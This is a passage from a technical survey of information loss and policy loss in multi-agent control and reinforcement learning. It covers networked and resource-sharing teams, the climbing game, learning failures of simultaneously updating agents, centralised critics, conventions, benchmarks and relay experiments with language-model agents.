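where Γ and δ are constants and δ is less than 1. This also limits the information loss. The bound shrinks exponentially with κ, so the number of steps an agent must see grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- Some control rule can bring the system to rest (*stabilisability*).
- Any part of the state that would not die out without control shows up in the cost (*detectability*).
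- The number of agents at distance d grows more slowly than exponentially. This is true of grids of any fixed dimension. In a branching tree it can fail, because the number of distant agents may grow as fast as their individual influence fades.
- κ is large enough for the shortened rule to keep the system stable. If the system is unstable, the cost is infinite.

Shin and colleagues apply the theorem to controlling temperature in buildings with many zones and frequency in power grids. Its constants don't depend on the number of zones or grid nodes, provided its conditions hold equally well at every size. This is harder to show if only some zones have their own heating or cooling.

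Shin and colleagues point out that distant agents matter less because a well-behaved system needs little preparation for faraway events, not because disturbances take time to arrive. A central controller anticipates a distant disturbance and starts to respond at once, but the response is small. As a system gets closer to being impossible to stabilise, the influence of distant states fades more slowly with distance.

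The constants are of little practical use, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tend to be conservative. The constants depend on an upper limit L for the size of the system's matrices, a decay rate α for the controlled system and a minimum penalty γ on control. With L = 2 and α = γ = ½, δ differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁰, so the bound would hardly fall across any real network. To find out how far an agent needs to see, an engineer has to compute the central controller's rule for the actual system and check how quickly its weights fall.

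The known guarantee is weaker for agents that learn by reinforcement. In *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) give what they describe as the first bounds on the gap between local and centralised policies for such agents. The gap shrinks polynomially with κ, not exponentially. Their objective includes a bonus for randomness in the agents' actions, so they compare local policies with the best centralised policy for that modified objective. Their algorithm learns a policy close to this optimum from local information. Earlier methods guaranteed only a stationary point, where small changes to the local policies bring no improvement.

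More recently, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for continuous states and actions in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces*. Their algorithm provably gets close to a stationary point within a given class of local policies. This doesn't bound the policy loss or the information loss, because a stationary point can be far from the best local policy, as Witsenhausen's linear pairs are.

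Whether influence fades with distance can also depend on the agents' policies. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents, in which agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action. A test based only on the environment would find the strongest possible link between them. Agent 1's state does affect agent 2 that strongly if agent 1 reacts sharply to its own state, but it has almost no effect if agent 1 acts almost the same way in every state.

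Their condition combines the two factors in a matrix H, whose entries bound how much each agent's current state can affect each agent's next state under the current policies. If every eigenvalue of H is smaller than 1 in magnitude, ignoring agents more than κ steps away causes an error that shrinks exponentially as κ grows. The condition matters most when the objective is long-run average reward, because discounting future rewards would produce some decay on its own.

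Designers can make the condition easier to satisfy by having agents choose more randomly, since their actions then respond less to small changes in what they see. But more random policies are usually further from the best achievable reward. Missing information then matters less partly because agents make less use of what they observe.

### Many components

When all the agents draw on the same power supply or budget, they are all direct neighbours, so distance does not reduce the loss. Having many agents still can.

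Groves and Radner's resource-allocation model gives an early example. They compared the exchange of a price and quantities with complete communication, in which every manager learns everything. The exchange does worse because an enterprise manager must make local decisions without knowing what the other enterprises reported, and so without knowing exactly how much of the resource will arrive. But the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many enterprises there are, while the value of the exchange grows at least in proportion to their number, so the percentage loss tends to zero.

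One example is their single-resource model with a known supply, random production parameters of variance 1, and an interaction of 0.5 between the resource and the local decision. With 10 enterprises, the price exchange gains 14.5 over no communication, and complete communication gains 15.0. With 100 enterprises, the gains are 164.5 and 165.0. The difference between the two gains never exceeds 0.56.

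The result requires that the enterprises be broadly comparable, so that none has an unlimited weight or variance, and that at least a fixed fraction of them use each resource. Groves and Radner also assume that the random parameters are independent, on the grounds that the parameters represent local variations in technology, working conditions and supply.

Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compared two patterns of communication. In one, the resource manager has full information but each process manager makes decisions using only local information. In the other, everyone has full information. If the processes' parameters are independent and identically distributed, the extra communication adds almost nothing to the average output per process in a large team.

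In *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, Groves and Hart (1982) showed that even the resource manager needs very little information. Each firm calculates a demand from local information and receives that amount until the resource runs out. With suitable demand rules, output per firm still approaches the full-information maximum as the number of firms grows.

Having many agents does not guarantee a small loss if a few of them matter much more than the rest. In an example from *Decentralized Allocation of Resources Among Many Producers* (Artstein and Wets, 1989), all but one of the producers make 2 units of output from each unit of the resource, and the last one makes 3. A central planner would give that producer everything and get an average output of 3. A plan based on the typical producer gets about 2, however many producers there are. Instead of independence, Artstein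 and Wets require that the producers be a representative sample of a known population and that no small minority can account for a large share of the potential profit.

*On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) extends the idea to decisions over time. Its N identical agents affect each other only through the proportions of agents in each state and taking each action. If future rewards are discounted heavily enough, policies that use only an agent's own state come within a constant times 1/√N of the best policies that use everyone's. Reducing this bound by a factor of ten therefore requires a hundred times as many agents. In an infinite population the proportions would change predictably, so each agent can calculate them from their starting values instead of observing them.

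### Shocks that reach everyone

The power-supply problem with N agents shows what happens when the agents' observations are not independent. Let the cost be

Σᵢ (uᵢ − xᵢ)² + (λ/N)(Σᵢ uᵢ)²

The targets have mean 0 and variance 1, every pair has correlation ρ, and agent i sees only xᵢ. Dividing λ by N keeps the strain on the supply comparable as agents are added. Let m be the variance of the average target:

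m = (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

A central controller sets uᵢ = xᵢ − λx̄/(1 + λ), where x̄ is now the average target. Its cost per agent is

C/N = λm/(1 + λ)

For the team, try uᵢ = axᵢ as before. Agent i expects each of the others to take the action aρxᵢ, so the stationarity condition is a − 1 + λam = 0. This gives a = 1/(1 + λm) and

T/N = λm/(1 + λm)

The information loss per agent is therefore

λm[1/(1 + λm) − 1/(1 + λ)]

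If the targets are independent, m = 1/N and the loss per agent tends to zero. If they are correlated, m tends to ρ and the loss per agent tends to

λρ[1/(1 + λρ) − 1/(1 + λ)]

With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 0.083, compared with a centralised cost of 0.25 per agent.

| Agents | Loss per agent, ρ = 0 | Total loss, ρ = 0 | Loss per agent, ρ = 0.5 | Total loss, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
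| 10 | 0.041 | 0.41 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.083 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 83 |

With independent targets, the total loss levels off at 0.5, much as in Groves and Radner's model. Whether this is a small percentage depends on the comparison. The minimum cost under a central controller is also 0.5, so a large team's cost is twice as high. But agents that saw nothing would have a cost of N, so as N grows, the loss soon becomes negligible compared with the reduction in cost that comes from their observations.

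Correlation between the agents' targets has opposite effects in small and large teams. With two agents, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the loss, because each agent's target helps it predict the other's. With five or more, the same correlation increases the loss, because the individual parts of the targets largely cancel out in the total but the part they share does not. On a hot afternoon, for example, every cooling unit in a building may need more power. A central controller can average all the readings and determine the shared part almost exactly. Each unit has only its own reading and can't tell how much of it is due to the weather and how much to a fault or a crowded room. If the correlation is exactly 1, the loss disappears, because one reading then reveals all the others. The loss persists in a team of any size when every agent observes a shared shock only imprecisely.

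Designers who wrongly assume that agents' targets are independent add a policy loss. In a large team with independent targets, the best rule is very close to uᵢ = xᵢ, because an agent can't predict the total from its own target. If the correlation is actually 0.5, that rule has a cost of 0.5 per agent, compared with 0.333 for the best team rule and 0.25 for a central controller. Two thirds of the shortfall relative to central control is then policy loss, which better rules could remove without any communication.

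Removing the rest takes very little communication. The central controller's rule for agent i depends only on xᵢ and the average target, so broadcasting that average to all the agents reduces the information loss to zero, regardless of the correlation or the number of agents.

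## What goes wrong when the policies are learned

Information loss is measured by comparing the best policies under two information structures. Agents trained by reinforcement learning start with more or less random behaviour and adjust it in whatever direction seems to raise the reward, so they can stop well short of the team optimum even in problems with no information loss.

### Poor stopping points

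A standard example is the *climbing game*, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose A, B or C without observing anything, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents can get the best reward, 11, by choosing A every time, which requires no information. A central controller could do no better, so the information loss is zero and any shortfall from 11 is policy loss.

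Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the agents learn if both begin by choosing at random. Agent 1 gets 11, −30 or 0 from A, depending on agent 2's action, for an average of −6.3. B averages −7.7 and C averages 3.7. Agent 2's averages for A, B and C are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore shift towards C. When an agent explores, by trying actions other than the one it currently rates highest, it exposes the other to the −30 penalties, which make A look bad. As both agents turn to C, they also have fewer chances to discover that choosing A together yields 11.

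This problem is called *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents prefer actions that do well on average against arbitrary choices by a partner. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes what tends to happen next. Once both agents choose C most of the time, one of them can gain by moving to B, and the other then follows. The reward rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and stays there. An agent that switches from B to A alone gets −30, so the pair has reached a person-by-person optimum, as Witsenhausen's linear pairs do. Agent 2 would already have to choose A about 77% of the time, and B the rest, for A to become agent 1's best choice.

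Even the step from 5 to 6 depends on how much the agents still explore. If agent 1 mostly chooses C but tries A and B more than 4% of the time each, the risk of −30 makes it better for agent 2 to stay with C. This might partly explain why agents settle on different payoffs in different experiments. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, with 50 runs per method, agents choosing separately settled on 5. In Bhustali, Morato and colleagues' *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), several such methods usually settled on 7. In both studies, central controllers that chose both actions found 11.

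Agents can avoid the trap with a different learning rule. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) uses "optimistic" updates, which give less weight to bad results because a partner's exploration may have caused them. Over 25 rounds of the climbing game, its agents earned the maximum of 275, while three other methods earned 150 or 175. Optimistic updates can mislead an agent when rewards depend on luck. An action that pays 20 one time in ten and −10 otherwise has an average of −7, but an agent that ignored the bad results would prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 5.

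Theoretical guarantees often don't ensure that a team finds its best joint policy. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) gives an algorithm for agents that see the state and their own costs but don't know that other agents exist. In a team, it converges with probability 1 to policies that no agent can improve alone. Agents that always choose B in the climbing game would satisfy this guarantee, even though another pair of actions gives the team a higher reward.

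Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, guarantee convergence to the team optimum. Their agents explore on two timescales, keeping their policies fixed long enough to evaluate them before trying others. However, every agent must see the full state, so the guarantee covers only problems where dividing control causes no information loss.

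Results for agents that see less are weaker. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) proves that independent learners can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium when each has its own partly hidden state that the others' actions don't affect. In a team, such an equilibrium is again an approximate person-by-person optimum. For large teams whose members know how the whole population is distributed across states, *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) lists finding an independent learner that gets close to the global optimum as an open problem.

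Some learning rules do favour the best equilibrium. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), Pradelski and Young introduced a rule in 2012 that selects Pareto-optimal equilibria, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for every agent. When the agents share a reward, such an equilibrium is the team optimum.

### Agents that update at the same time

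The climbing game has more than one person-by-person optimum. Learning can also fail when there is only one, and when every agent computes its best reply perfectly.

Suppose six agents share a power supply, with the cost

Σᵢ (uᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ(Σᵢ uᵢ)²

Let λ = 1, and let the targets have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. As before, agent i sees only xᵢ. The strain term is no longer divided by the number of agents, so each added agent puts more pressure on the others.

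If all the other agents use the rule uⱼ = axⱼ, agent i expects each of them to take the action 0.5axᵢ. Its best reply is to multiply its own target by

a′ = (1 − 2.5a)/2 = 0.5 − 1.25a

The only fixed point is a = 2/9, which gives the unique team optimum by Radner's theorem. Its cost is T = 14/3, or about 4.667. A central controller would have a cost of 3, so the information loss is about 1.667.

Suppose all six agents start idle, with a = 0, and repeatedly switch to their best replies. If they all switch together, each round multiplies the difference between a and 2/9 by −1.25. The table compares this with the agents switching one at a time, each replying to the latest rules of the other five.

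| Rounds completed | Multiplier, all switch together | Cost, all switch together | Cost, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.000 | 6.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 6.750 | 4.893 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 7.922 | 4.675 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 9.753 | 4.668 |

When the others are idle, the supply has spare capacity, so every agent uses more, and together they overload it. Each agent then assumes that the other five will keep overloading it, and cuts back so far that its multiplier becomes negative, meaning it consumes less than planned when it would like more. The swings keep growing, and the policy loss rises by 56% each round. Switching one agent at a time cannot diverge like this, because no switch raises the shared cost.

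Six is the smallest number of agents for which this happens at these settings. With five, the agents alternate between two rules forever, and with four or fewer they converge.

The same thing can happen when separate groups of engineers retrain components. Suppose all six agents were idle last month, and six groups each train one agent to be the best reply to that month's logs. Each group finds in its own test that its new agent lowers the cost from 6 to 5.5. The cost is 5.5 after the first release and 5.25 after the second. The third release makes no difference, but the fourth raises the cost to 5.5, the fifth to 6 and the sixth to 6.75. Spreading out the releases doesn't help if all the agents learned from the same old logs. Each group needs to retrain on data that includes the releases before its own.

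Smaller changes also help. If every agent moves only halfway towards its best reply, the error is multiplied by −0.125 instead of −1.25 and soon disappears, even when all six move at once. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* notes that simultaneous updates can cycle, while smoothed updates with a suitable step size converge. Most reinforcement learning takes small steps, so large swings are a greater danger when engineers train each component to completion against fixed recordings of the others.

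The underlying difficulty is that each agent's learning problem changes as the others learn. Researchers often justify single-agent methods by treating the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this justification holds when the others' policies are frozen but fails when they are all learning.

Taking turns prevents the swings, but agents can still stop short of the team optimum if the cost has a kink, as in the earlier example of two agents with matching settings. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) proves that, for a class of coordination games, taking turns leads to the best equilibrium if the collective part of the payoff is differentiable.

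### What centralised training can repair

Training usually happens in a simulator, where agents can use information they won't have once deployed. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this. In a common version, each agent has an *actor*, which is its policy, and learns with the help of a *critic*, which is used only during training and estimates the reward that will follow an action. A central critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, while a local critic receives only those of its own agent.

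Extra information in training can reduce the policy loss but not the information loss. The actors still run on local observations, so their cost cannot fall below T. In the four-digit code problem, a central critic could score every guess perfectly, but agent 2 would still have to guess the code.

Lyu and colleagues show why a central critic doesn't solve the climbing game, even though it can learn all nine rewards, including the 11. Agent 1 controls only its own action, so its update for action A averages the reward over agent 2's actions. If agent 2 chooses at random, that average is −6.3, the same value a local critic would estimate. Lyu and colleagues also prove more generally that central and local critics give the same expected update if both are accurate and use the agents' full histories.

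An agent's individual updates are at least as noisy with a central critic as with a local one. In Lyu and colleagues' breakfast example, one agent picks the food and the other the drink. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent picks at random, a local critic assigns cereal a steady value of 1.5. A central critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so the first agent's updates vary because of a choice it doesn't control.

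Some central critics use only the true state, not the agents' histories. These critics can push the policies in the wrong direction even on average, because the state does not record what the agents have found out. Lyu and colleagues advise against them where agents have to gather information, and recommend critics that use both the state and the histories.

In most of the experiments, central and local critics that used histories performed about equally well. One exception was Dectiger, where the agents should listen for a few steps and then open the same safe door. Agents with a central critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door immediately, while those with local critics did better. In another task, two agents could push a heavy box to a distant target for 100 points or a nearer one for 10. With either kind of critic, they pushed it to the nearer target.

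Other evidence favours central critics. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared two versions of the same algorithm, one with a central critic and one with local critics, on 32 tasks. The median difference favoured the central critic in 29 of them, though often only slightly. Its advantage was largest on tasks where separate agents control the limbs of a simulated robot. These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that both critics are already accurate. In practice, critics learn from limited data, and a central critic takes into account the partners' actions, which a local critic has to treat as noise.

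Bhustali and colleagues compare several learning methods with a near-optimal central policy, which is rarely done. Four agents each maintain one component of a system and can inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The system works as long as at least a given number of components work. The table shows how much more each method cost than the central policy, using the best of ten training runs. In the first method, every agent has all the information but chooses its actions separately. In the others, each agent has information only about its own component.

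| Components needed | All information, separate choices | Central critic (IACC) | Local critic (IAC) | Central critic (MAPPO) | Local critic (IPPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 4.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| 1 of 4 | 6.8% | 6.3% | 14.9% | 7.4% | 8.6% |

IACC and IAC reuse stored experience, while MAPPO and IPPO learn only from new experience. Across these two pairs, the method with a central critic has the lower cost in seven of eight comparisons. The advantage is largest for IACC when the system needs only one working component.

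The average excess cost across seven methods, including two that the table omits, rises from 0.3% when the system needs all four components to 10.3% when it needs only one. Spare components make the agents' decisions more interdependent. If the system needs every component, each agent should keep its own in good condition whatever the others do. If one is enough, the agents following the near-optimal policy maintain the first two and let the more expensive ones fail, so whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the other agents plan to do.

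Bhustali and colleagues say their gap can include both the effects of restricted information and control and the effects of learning errors. The table partly separates the two. Agents with all the information have no information loss, so their 6.8% gap in the last row is policy loss. The IACC agents had a gap of 6.3% with only local information. If the central policy is optimal, the information loss in that row is therefore at most 6.3% of the central cost. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because the solver's policy had a cost of 50.4 and the solver proved only that no policy costs less than 43.7.

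Two of the seven methods have a more specific weakness. They estimate the team's reward by combining separate scores for each agent, so that each agent can act by maximising its own score. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a case with two failed components and a large penalty if the system stays down. Adding up separate scores leads both agents to repair, which is right if the system needs both components but wasteful if it needs only one.

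### Conventions and new partners

Agents that train together can also come to rely on arbitrary agreements. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they press the same one of two buttons and 0 otherwise. One training run may settle on the left button and another on the right. Each team always earns 1, but a team with one agent from each run would earn 0. Garrido-Merchán argues that treating a team as one decision maker that chooses joint actions preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will aim for.

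Such an agreement is a *convention*, which works only while all partners keep to it. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces a game to study how readily agents form conventions. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the others' actions, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent sees its two neighbours' actions from the previous step. In a "blind" version, the agents see nothing, not even their own past actions.

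After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow fixed cycles of actions, repeating each action several times before moving to the next. The cycles start at a random point in each episode.

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
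| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the sighted ones while their partners stayed the same. The sighted agents' actions also depended only weakly on what they saw. This result is consistent with team theory. The four agents can agree to choose the same action forever and always predict it, which gives a perfect score without any observations. A central controller can do no better, so the original game has no information loss.

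The new partners changed the problem because the learning agents now have to infer their partners' starting points. When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with fixed partners, those with memory learned to identify the cycles and predict well. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The sighted agents with memory could therefore have done better than 4.80 with the same observations, so at least part of their drop was policy loss.

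A high joint score for separately trained components is weak evidence that any one of them would work with a new partner. A better test is to pair each component with partners from other training runs. Relying on a convention learned in training does no harm if the partners never change, and an agent that follows a convention instead of its sensors is also unaffected by sensor noise.

### Does success on benchmarks refute the theory?

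Learned agents do well on many tasks that researchers describe as Dec-POMDPs, even though the general problem is NEXP-complete. That result is about the worst case, and a particular benchmark may involve little of what makes the worst case hard.

In the robots with separately controlled limbs, each agent observes the angles and speeds of its own joints and those of its immediate neighbours, and the shared goal is to move forward. In a 2025 study, Tessera and colleagues found that policies without memory did better overall on five such robots than policies with memory. Blind agents, which observed nothing, not even how much time had passed, still earned what the researchers call "non-trivial" returns on several of the robots. The researchers suggest that the current state of a robot's joints already determines the best forces to apply. If each limb's own readings contain most of the information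 its agent needs, dividing the control would cause little loss from missing information. Nobody has measured that loss directly, which would require knowing the best return that a single controller of the whole body could achieve.

The 2026 study extended the analysis to 37 scenarios in seven groups. Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory, using central and local critics, and applied six diagnostics to the results. The first compares the rewards of agents with and without memory. Two others measure how strongly an agent's actions depend on its current observation and on its earlier history. The last three look for links between agents:

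- whether one agent's private information helps predict another's action;
- whether agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain;
- whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action.

The table counts the scenarios in which at least one kind of trained agent met the study's criteria.

| Scenarios | Total | Memory helps | Private information predicts a teammate's action | Simultaneous actions linked | Past predicts a teammate's action |
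|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving particles (MPE) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Combat, original maps (SMAX V1) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combat, revised maps (SMAX V2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robots with separate limbs (MaBrax) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Card game (Hanabi) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared kitchen (Overcooked V1) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Kitchen with hidden information (Overcooked V2) | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
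| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The trained agents' actions depended to some extent on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory gave a statistically significant advantage in only 16 of them (43%). In the other 21, agents that reacted only to their current observation did about as well as agents with memory, or better.

This result is evidence about the agents as much as the tasks, and finding no significant advantage over ten runs does not prove that memory is useless. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out why a partner gave a particular clue, so remembering past clues should help. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to training methods that failed to make good use of memory. They also caution that their diagnostics describe learned behaviour, so stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results.

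The exact value of the private-information measure should be zero for any team whose agents act only on their own observations. Such an agent cannot react to anything outside its own history, so a teammate's private information should add nothing to a prediction of its actions that already accounts for that whole history. Positive estimates probably arise because the statistical method cannot fully account for a long and detailed history. To check for noise, the study shuffled each agent's actions in time, but this also breaks the link between the actions and the agent's own history, so it does not rule out this explanation. The measure still seems to reflect something real about the tasks, since it was positive in one of five original kitchens and in nine of eleven kitchens designed to hide information. But it does not measure how much reward the agents lose because they can't share what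 they know.

A good benchmark score shows that the team optimum T is no higher than the cost the agents achieved. If blind agents achieve nearly the same cost as an ideal central controller, the observations are worth very little in that task, and so is sharing them. A poor score is harder to interpret because it may reflect missing information, a bad stopping point or unstable training. None of the 37 scenarios has a known C or T that could distinguish these causes.

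An experimenter can estimate the information loss more accurately by giving every agent the missing observations, retraining the whole team and comparing the results. This still compares trained policies rather than optimal ones. The extra observations make the learning problem larger, so agents may do worse with them, as they did with full sharing over ten steps in the Grid3x3 meeting problem.

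## Language-model agents with divided information

Testing how much extra observations help is much easier with language-model agents than with agents that need retraining. Language-model agents read text and respond by writing messages, editing files or running other software, so an experimenter can paste the missing information into the prompt and run the same model again.

When agents can exchange messages, the team optimum T depends on both the best messages and the best final actions. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's payoff and the messages can carry all the relevant information, the information loss is again zero, so the whole shortfall is policy loss. Most studies of these agents report success rates, so their losses are measured in percentage points.

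### A limit on delegation

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models a group of agents as a network in which messages flow towards a last agent, which takes the final action A. All the agents may share some evidence, such as the user's request, and individual agents may add private evidence, such as the result of a database query. The loss ℓ(A, Y) depends on A and on an unknown Y, such as the right answer to a question.

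Let Z be all the evidence that enters the network, and let V(Z) be the lowest expected loss that one decision maker could achieve with Z. Ao and colleagues prove that every such network satisfies

E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(Z)

The proof is the earlier argument that C cannot exceed T. A central decision maker with Z could simulate the whole network, including any random choices, and take the same action.

V(Z) is the loss of an ideal reasoner that draws every valid conclusion from the evidence by Bayes' rule. A real language model might miss something that a second agent would notice when criticising the first one's answer. The second agent then reduces the policy loss, which is consistent with the theorem. But rereading the same evidence cannot lower V(Z) itself, because that requires new evidence, such as a test result.

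Suppose all the evidence is one shared body of text, B, but the last agent sees only a message with at most K possible values. Ao and colleagues prove that the best network does exactly as well as the best rule for turning B into one of K messages, so dividing the work among a planner, a worker and a critic cannot improve on that rule. For a multiple-choice question with four options, K = 4 is enough to avoid any loss of accuracy, because one agent can send the letter of the best answer and the last agent can repeat it.

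A letter is not enough if the last agent has to report probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, an agent that gives the true answer probability q has a loss of −log q. Seeing M instead of B raises the lowest expected loss by the *conditional mutual information* I(Y; B | M), which is the information B adds about Y once the agent has the message M. This increase is zero if M leads to the same probabilities as B.

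In a chain of agents, the losses from successive handovers add up. Suppose that the answer is yes or no with equal probability, that the evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time, and that each handover reverses the message 10% of the time. The lowest expected loss is 0.469 bits for an agent that sees the evidence itself. It rises by 0.211 bits to 0.680 after one handover, and by another 0.122 to 0.802 after two.

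### The relay experiment

Ao and colleagues also tested chains of real models on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The first agent in each chain saw the question, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, and the last agent chose an answer.

| Agents in the chain | Accuracy with gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
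| 5 | 22.5% |

The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% in a chain of three.

These drops are policy loss. The first agent in the chain of three was instructed to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking, without answering it. It still had room to copy out the question and its options for the next agent to work from. In the longest chain, four of the five agents never saw the question, but the last one could still have matched the 25% chance rate by ignoring its message and guessing.

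Another chain of three agents recovered some of the loss by passing on four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. Accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for prose on the same 50 questions. The prose figure of 43.5% covers all 200 questions, so it is not the right comparison. The agents in the probability chain were prompted to give only four numbers, while the single agent was prompted to think step by step. Some of the remaining shortfall relative to the single agent may therefore come from less reasoning before the first message.

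The experiment shows how badly a relay can work when its prompts discourage the useful message. It did not test the planners and critics that companies build, which can often read the original request, so it provides little evidence about them. The theorem's case of shared evidence covers those systems.

Another experiment does isolate the effect of missing information. Ao and colleagues invented 200 entities and asked a single agent four-option questions about them. Accuracy was 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. Without the tool, no reasoning could reliably beat chance. If the tool always returned the relevant fact, the remaining 17.3 points of error were policy loss.

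### Decisive facts spread across a team

In most real teams, each member starts with part of the evidence. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems with evidence divided this way in *TeamGym*, using contracts, court cases, tax rules, company filings, medical records and software. For each problem, they looked for a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer but leave it open if any one is missing. For example, deciding whether a supplier may end a contract might require both a notice clause and a later amendment to it. They had a model check that the full set supported the answer, and then that it no longer did with any one fact removed.

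They compared three conditions, using eight language models and problems from twelve collections of documents:

| What the agents receive | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|
| One model receives all the decisive facts | – |
| Each participant receives one fact; a coordinator questions them in turn and decides | −22.9 points |
| Each participant receives documents that contain its fact | A further −19.9 points |

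Park and colleagues call the first drop the communication gap and the second the retrieval gap.

If messages are long enough for every participant to repeat its fact when asked, the coordinator can learn everything the single model knew. The information loss is then zero, and the communication gap is policy loss. This loss may occur because the coordinator asked the wrong question or misread the replies, or because a participant left out part of its fact.

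Very short messages could lose some information. Park and colleagues varied the length limit for GPT-5.5 on two legal collections, with participants working from documents. Success rose from 55.3% with 32 tokens per message to 78.6% with 128, but did not rise further with 256, so length no longer seems to limit the agents by 128 tokens. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one, so 32 tokens may not hold a long contract clause.

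The cause of the retrieval gap is harder to identify. An agent that is given a single fact also learns that the fact matters. An agent with a long document has to work out which facts matter, and this may depend on facts that only other agents hold. Part of the gap could be information loss if the coordinator has too few turns to ask follow-up questions. Another part may not come from dividing the information, since a single model that read all the documents would also have to find the facts.

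### When more text or better questions change the result

Some of TeamGym's follow-up tests identify policy loss directly, because they leave the decisive facts in place. In one, Park and colleagues used 44 tax problems in which some participants held no decisive fact. When they gave background documents only to those participants, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%, even though the informed participants' inputs did not change.

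Park and colleagues then kept all the messages fixed and reran only the final decision. The success rate was 21.2% with the complete transcript and 68.9% after they deleted the uninformed participants' messages. The informed participants' messages were the same in both cases, so the extra text should have done little or no harm to a decision maker that weighed the evidence properly. The test doesn't show whether the deleted messages did harm because they were wrong, distracting or simply long.

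Another follow-up concerned teams in which one participant held all but one of the decisive facts. The coordinator often asked that participant a narrow question and got only part of what the participant knew. On 59 finance problems, teams that spoke in a fixed order scored 17.8 points higher than teams questioned by a coordinator when each participant had one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one participant had nearly all of them. When Park and colleagues replaced the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute", which required no new information, the coordinator's extra disadvantage in the second case disappeared.

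The best way to organise the conversation also depends on the model that makes the decision. With a Qwen3 model as both participant and decision maker, teams did better when each speaker could read the earlier messages than when all spoke at once. With GPT-5.5 as the decision maker, teams did better when all spoke at once. Reading earlier messages let later speakers combine facts but also repeat errors, and a stronger decision maker gained less from having the facts combined for it. The success rates of different communication arrangements therefore partly reflect how well particular models use them.

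Training gives another lower bound on the policy loss. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward based only on the final decision. In teams without a coordinator, its score on a set of financial problems rose from 21.9% to 41.1%. Training did not change the facts the participants had, so the untrained team's policy loss on that score was at least 19 points. On unfamiliar problems with four participants, the score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%. The trained agents brought more participants into the conversation, although they were not rewarded for doing so.

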